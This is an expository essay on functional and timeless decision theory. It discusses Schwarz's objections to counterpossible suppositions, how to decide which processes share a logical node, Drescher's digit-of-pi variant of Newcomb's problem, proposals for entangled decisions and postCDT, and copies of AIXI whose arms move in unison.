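Schwarz, who refereed the FDT paper, raises the same problem in *On Functional Decision Theory*. Mathematicians who suppose that there is a largest prime are willing to derive anything that follows, including a contradiction. If FDT's suppositions work the same way, then supposing that FDT recommends two-boxing implies both that box B is empty and that it contains a million dollars. Yudkowsky and Soares point to mathematicians who reason comfortably about unproved conjectures, as Yudkowsky does with Fermat's Last Theorem.

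The comparison with mathematicians fits an agent who is still deliberating, since she doesn't yet know which of the outputs she is considering is impossible. But a mathematician exploring a conjecture keeps every theorem she has proved and accepts whatever follows. An FDT agent must refuse some valid inferences, because her program's code and a false claim about its output together imply every statement, and the comparison doesn't show which inferences to refuse.

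Schwarz also argues that such suppositions make an agent's probabilities incoherent, because the agent would remain certain of the axioms of arithmetic while giving probability 1 to something they refute. A reasoner who gives probability one half to a wrong answer to a multiplication problem is already incoherent in a milder way, so the objection doesn't show that computation nodes are useless for forecasting. It is more damaging to Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that a theorem of Joyce's applies to FDT. The theorem derives expected-utility maximisation from constraints on an agent's preferences and beliefs, and Schwarz notes that it assumes the agent's probabilities stay coherent when she supposes an act.

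Schwarz also worries about what to hold fixed. FDT gives outputs for countless decision problems, and an agent who supposes a different output for one has to decide what happens to the rest. Suppose she faces Newcomb's problem today with $1,000 in box A, and will face it tomorrow with $1,001. It is hard to imagine a sensible procedure that takes both boxes today and only one tomorrow. But if tomorrow's output changes along with today's, she will choose today's act partly for the advantages of a different act in a different problem. Soares and Fallenstein asked more generally which laws of logic would fail if an algorithm returned something else, and how this would affect other statements. They weren't sure that such questions were meaningful.

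Schwarz asks why the agent has to suppose something impossible. She could suppose that she is the kind of person who takes one box in this problem, which is true of some people. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar idea, in which the agent imagines using a different decision function, but they think it doesn't help. The predictor predicts the agent's actual function, so to get the right answer she would have to imagine the predictor treating that function as if it behaved like the other one, which is the original counterpossible.

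Their argument is unconvincing when the predictor physically examines the agent. If she had been a different kind of person at 7 a.m., the predictor would have examined a different kind of person, and that is possible. The argument works better for twins. If the agent had been a cooperative kind of person, her twin might have been one too, or the two might not have been twins, and the supposition doesn't determine which.

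Yudkowsky and Soares repeat Yudkowsky's objection to Bob that CDT agents also imagine impossible things. Schwarz denies this. He thinks someone who considers taking one box imagines that her decision function returns "one box" and that the predictor may have made a mistake.

### Which processes share a node

Even if an agent could suppose a different output, it would still have to work out what else that output affects. Yudkowsky and Soares say that two physical systems *subjunctively depend* on a function if both compute it. Calculators in Paris and Tokyo that add the same numbers both depend on the sum. If both calculators happen to be pink, their colours don't depend on each other, because the one in Tokyo would still be pink if someone had bought a green one in Paris. The calculators don't need a common origin, since humans and aliens could discover arithmetic separately and build machines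 that agree.

Exact copies of a program are the easiest case. Soares and Fallenstein ask how an agent would recognise her own algorithm if her opponent's version were in another programming language, or if someone had deliberately obscured it. Computability theory rules out a general method for deciding whether any two programs always give the same output, though an agent may be able to tell in particular cases.

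Notation causes a further difficulty. Suppose the agent's program prints 1 for "cooperate" and 0 for "defect", while her twin's program is the same except that it swaps the digits at the end. We could say that the twin runs the same computation with different labels, or a different computation that returns the opposite number. The code alone gives no reason to prefer either description. To decide what she would be changing, the agent has to find out what each machine does when it prints a 1. She could give the programs separate nodes and link them by a rule that their outputs are always opposite, but then she needs an account of arrows between computations.

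Most predictors don't contain a copy of anyone. Soares and Fallenstein consider an opponent in a prisoner's dilemma who does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. In their version, each player gets $2 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets $3 while the other player gets nothing. If the opponent's act depends on the agent's algorithm, the expected payoffs are:

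- Cooperate: 0.8 × $2 + 0.2 × $0 = $1.60
- Defect: 0.8 × $1 + 0.2 × $3 = $1.40

Cooperating is better if the opponent matches her more than 75% of the time. But the 80% figure doesn't show that the opponent's act depends on her algorithm. Past games against two different opponents could look exactly alike. One might have a rough but accurate idea of how she reasons. The other might guess from the town she grew up in, because people from that town usually cooperate. On FDT's account, only the first opponent's act depends on her algorithm. The second is like the predictor who looks only at the dot on a player's forehead, so she should defect.

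Real cases often fall between these two. A predictor might use a statistical model that partly captures how people reason and partly picks up traits correlated with their choices. Soares and Fallenstein say a satisfactory theory must explain how supposing a different output affects every other algorithm, including those that rely on an imperfect model of the agent. They think this will be difficult in general.

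Schwarz's *Procreation* example involves no predictor. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, the man might well not exist, and he prefers a miserable existence to none. According to Schwarz, FDT therefore advises him to have children, and he will have a much worse life than someone who follows CDT.

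A commenter replied that this leads to a regress, because the father would have needed the same reason for having children, and so would every earlier generation. The commenter thought the story would be inconsistent if each generation had to choose as the last one did. Schwarz answered that the correlation between father and son need not be perfect.

Yudkowsky and Soares's formula suggests another reply. The node in an FDT agent's graph is the output of FDT for her model of the world and her observations. The man's father had a different model and different observations, so strictly the father's decision has a different node. But the two outputs may still be related, and the formula doesn't specify how changing one would affect the other. If they are independent, two people who think in nearly the same way would have no reason to cooperate. If they always change together, the man has Schwarz's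 reason to have children.

### A digit of pi

Some correlations shouldn't get an arrow even when the agent is certain of them. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with an artificial agent that invests in a company and thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher knows whether there is a scandal and can predict the agent perfectly. She sends the agent a message asking for $100 million in two cases, either when there is no scandal and she predicts that the agent will pay, or when there is a scandal and she predicts that it will refuse. The message explains all this.

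Once the agent has the message, paying is conclusive evidence that there is no scandal, so EDT recommends paying to avoid the larger loss. But an agent disposed to pay loses $100 million in the 99.6% of cases without a scandal, and paying does not prevent a scandal. The causal graph has no arrow from payment to scandal, so CDT recommends refusing.

Drescher replaced the scandal with a mathematical fact in *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* (2010). Both boxes are transparent. The predictor has an infallible program that works out whether the agent would take one box on seeing the million dollars. Another program works out whether an extremely distant digit of pi is zero. The agent knows the digit's position but can't calculate its value, so she gives zero a probability of 10%. The predictor fills box B if exactly one of the two programs outputs yes.

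The agent sees that box B is full. If she takes one box, the digit of pi isn't zero, and if she takes both, it is. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky has the agent treat her choice as determining her own computation and "other computations dependent on that logical computation". When Drescher asked what "dependent" meant, the answer was roughly that computation A depends on computation B if learning B's output would give the agent new information about A. By that definition, the digit depends on her choice.

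Suppose that she also gets a billion dollars if the digit is zero, as in one version from the discussion. She compares $1,000,000 for one box with $1,001,001,000 for both, and takes both. But she can't change pi. With the digit's probability held at 10%, her chance of the billion is the same whichever rule she follows. Suppose that she would take both boxes if box B were empty. Leaving out the billion, the expected payoffs are:

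- Take one box when B is full: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $1,000 = $900,100
- Take both boxes when B is full: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

The graph that would give this answer has arrows leading from the choice and the digit towards the contents of box B, but no arrow from the choice to the digit. TDT one-boxes if it uses that graph. Drescher's example therefore requires a reason to leave out the arrow from the choice to the digit. In the scandal there is a physical reason to leave out the corresponding arrow, since paying the researcher doesn't affect what the company did. But a digit of pi has no date and nobody can intervene on it, so this kind of reason isn't available.

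Yudkowsky replied that this part of the theory was unfinished, and he suggested two approaches. One was to build an acyclic graph of mathematics itself, recording which facts make other facts true. Drescher asked whether its links would represent logical inference or something else, and what would prevent loops. Loops are a serious worry because two theorems can each imply the other. Drescher also asked why an agent who could detect mathematical dependence wouldn't simply use that ability to make her decisions.

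Yudkowsky also suggested treating mathematical facts that the agent learns by reasoning differently from those she learns by observation. She can infer the digit from her choice only because she has seen a full box. Another participant proposed a rule against reasoning from one logical fact to another through a physical fact, which blocks this inference. Drescher wasn't convinced that the distinction was meaningful. It does seem hard to apply to someone who multiplies on paper, since she learns the product partly by looking at what she has written.

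Yudkowsky claims in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* that a correctly drawn graph would solve 95% of the Newcomb-like problems he had seen. But he says his account of graphs didn't yet cover computations that depend on other computations, are uncertainly correlated with them, or reason about them without simulating them exactly. These include most realistic predictors.

### Entangled decisions

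A less ambitious approach keeps a CDT agent's existing causal graph and adds a few links. One LessWrong commenter proposed two-way edges for correlations that aren't causal. Information about the agent's choice would travel along these edges as well as along the arrows. In Newcomb's problem, she would then expect the box to be full if she took only that box. But chewing gum also correlates with the gene, so she would stop chewing gum too, and the proposal therefore needs some way to distinguish the predictor from the gene.

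Another LessWrong contributor proposed such a test while trying to derive timeless decisions from CDT, and wrote the definitions in Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The contributor treats an agent as a function that takes beliefs and a decision problem and returns an act. Roughly, two agents' decisions are *entangled* if the agents would act alike given the same beliefs. The agent then treats entangled decisions as changing together. A gene doesn't take beliefs and return acts, so this gives her no reason to give up gum. The contributor claims that the method also avoids the infinite regress that can arise when agents reason about each other's reasoning.

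To analyse the counterfactual mugging, the contributor assumed that the agent already had a graph with nodes for her choice, the predictor's forecast of it, and what the predictor imagines happening if the coin lands the other way. A reader asked where the graph's logical nodes came from. The reader also asked whether the agent was entangled with agents facing a predictor who was lying about the reward, since those agents would do better to refuse to pay.

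The reader thought it made sense to link decisions when an agent is unsure which of several agents she is, but not when she is unsure of a logical fact. The contributor replied by assuming that the graph contained only uncertainty about which agent she is. This is a large concession, because Yudkowsky added computation nodes to handle uncertainty about logical facts.

The contributor's method also refused to pay in the counterfactual mugging. Another definition seemed more promising. With a(b, d) for the act that agent a chooses given beliefs b and problem d, it requires, for every b:

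a₁(b, d₁) = a₂(b, d₁) and a₁(b, d₂) = a₂(b, d₂)

The contributor thought this might handle the mugging, but it means entanglement is no longer transitive. Anna and Beth may agree about problems 1 and 2, and Beth and Carla about problems 2 and 3, while Anna and Carla agree only about problem 2. The definition is also very strict, because it must hold "for every b". It suits exact copies, which were already the easiest case, but excludes any predictor whose model of the agent is wrong for even a few sets of beliefs, however accurate she usually is.

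*postCDT*, another LessWrong proposal, enforces agreement between copies by *post-selection*, discarding the cases in which they disagree. For example, the agent can set her own act to "cooperate", discard every case in which her twin defects, and calculate with the remaining cases. postCDT needs no node for an abstract computation, but its advice in the smoking lesion problem depends on how many copies the agent considers.

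For example, suppose half of all agents have the lesion, and 90% of those with it smoke, compared with 10% of the others. An agent who sets her own act to "smoke" leaves her probability of having the lesion at 50%. If she includes one copy with the same lesion status and keeps only the cases where the copy also smokes, the probability rises to 90%. With two copies, it is 0.81 ÷ (0.81 + 0.01), or nearly 99%. The method also gives imperfect answers in Transparent Newcomb, though they improve as the number of copies grows.

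### Arms that move in unison

One LessWrong commenter wondered how anyone could get the wrong graph, since nobody observes causation directly. The commenter imagined several copies of AIXI, an idealised agent that learns to predict the results of its own outputs. Each copy controls a robotic arm and can see all the arms, which always move in unison because the copies run the same program on the same inputs. Each copy will learn that it controls all the arms, and would need extra data to represent the others as independent of its choices.

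This partly answers the epistemic problem. The copies learn their arrows from experience, without a theory of what would happen if mathematics were different. Whenever a copy has chosen "up", every arm has gone up, and a model in which its output moves all the arms is accurate and simple.

An engineer could easily supply the extra data by fitting each arm with a device that occasionally overrides the copy's command and moves the arm at random. A copy would then sometimes see its own arm go up while the others went down. It would learn that moving its arm in this way has no effect on the other arms, although they still go up whenever it chooses "up" and the devices do nothing. The device sets one physical act, as CDT's surgery does, whereas an ordinary choice is accompanied by the same choice in every copy.

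A two-boxer can accept both findings and say that the copies' choices merely coincide. On this view, each copy has mistaken a reliable correlation for control, because nothing ever made its choice differ from the others' choices. The copies also have a long record of their own choices and the results, while someone who meets Newcomb's predictor only once has to rely on the results of other people's games.
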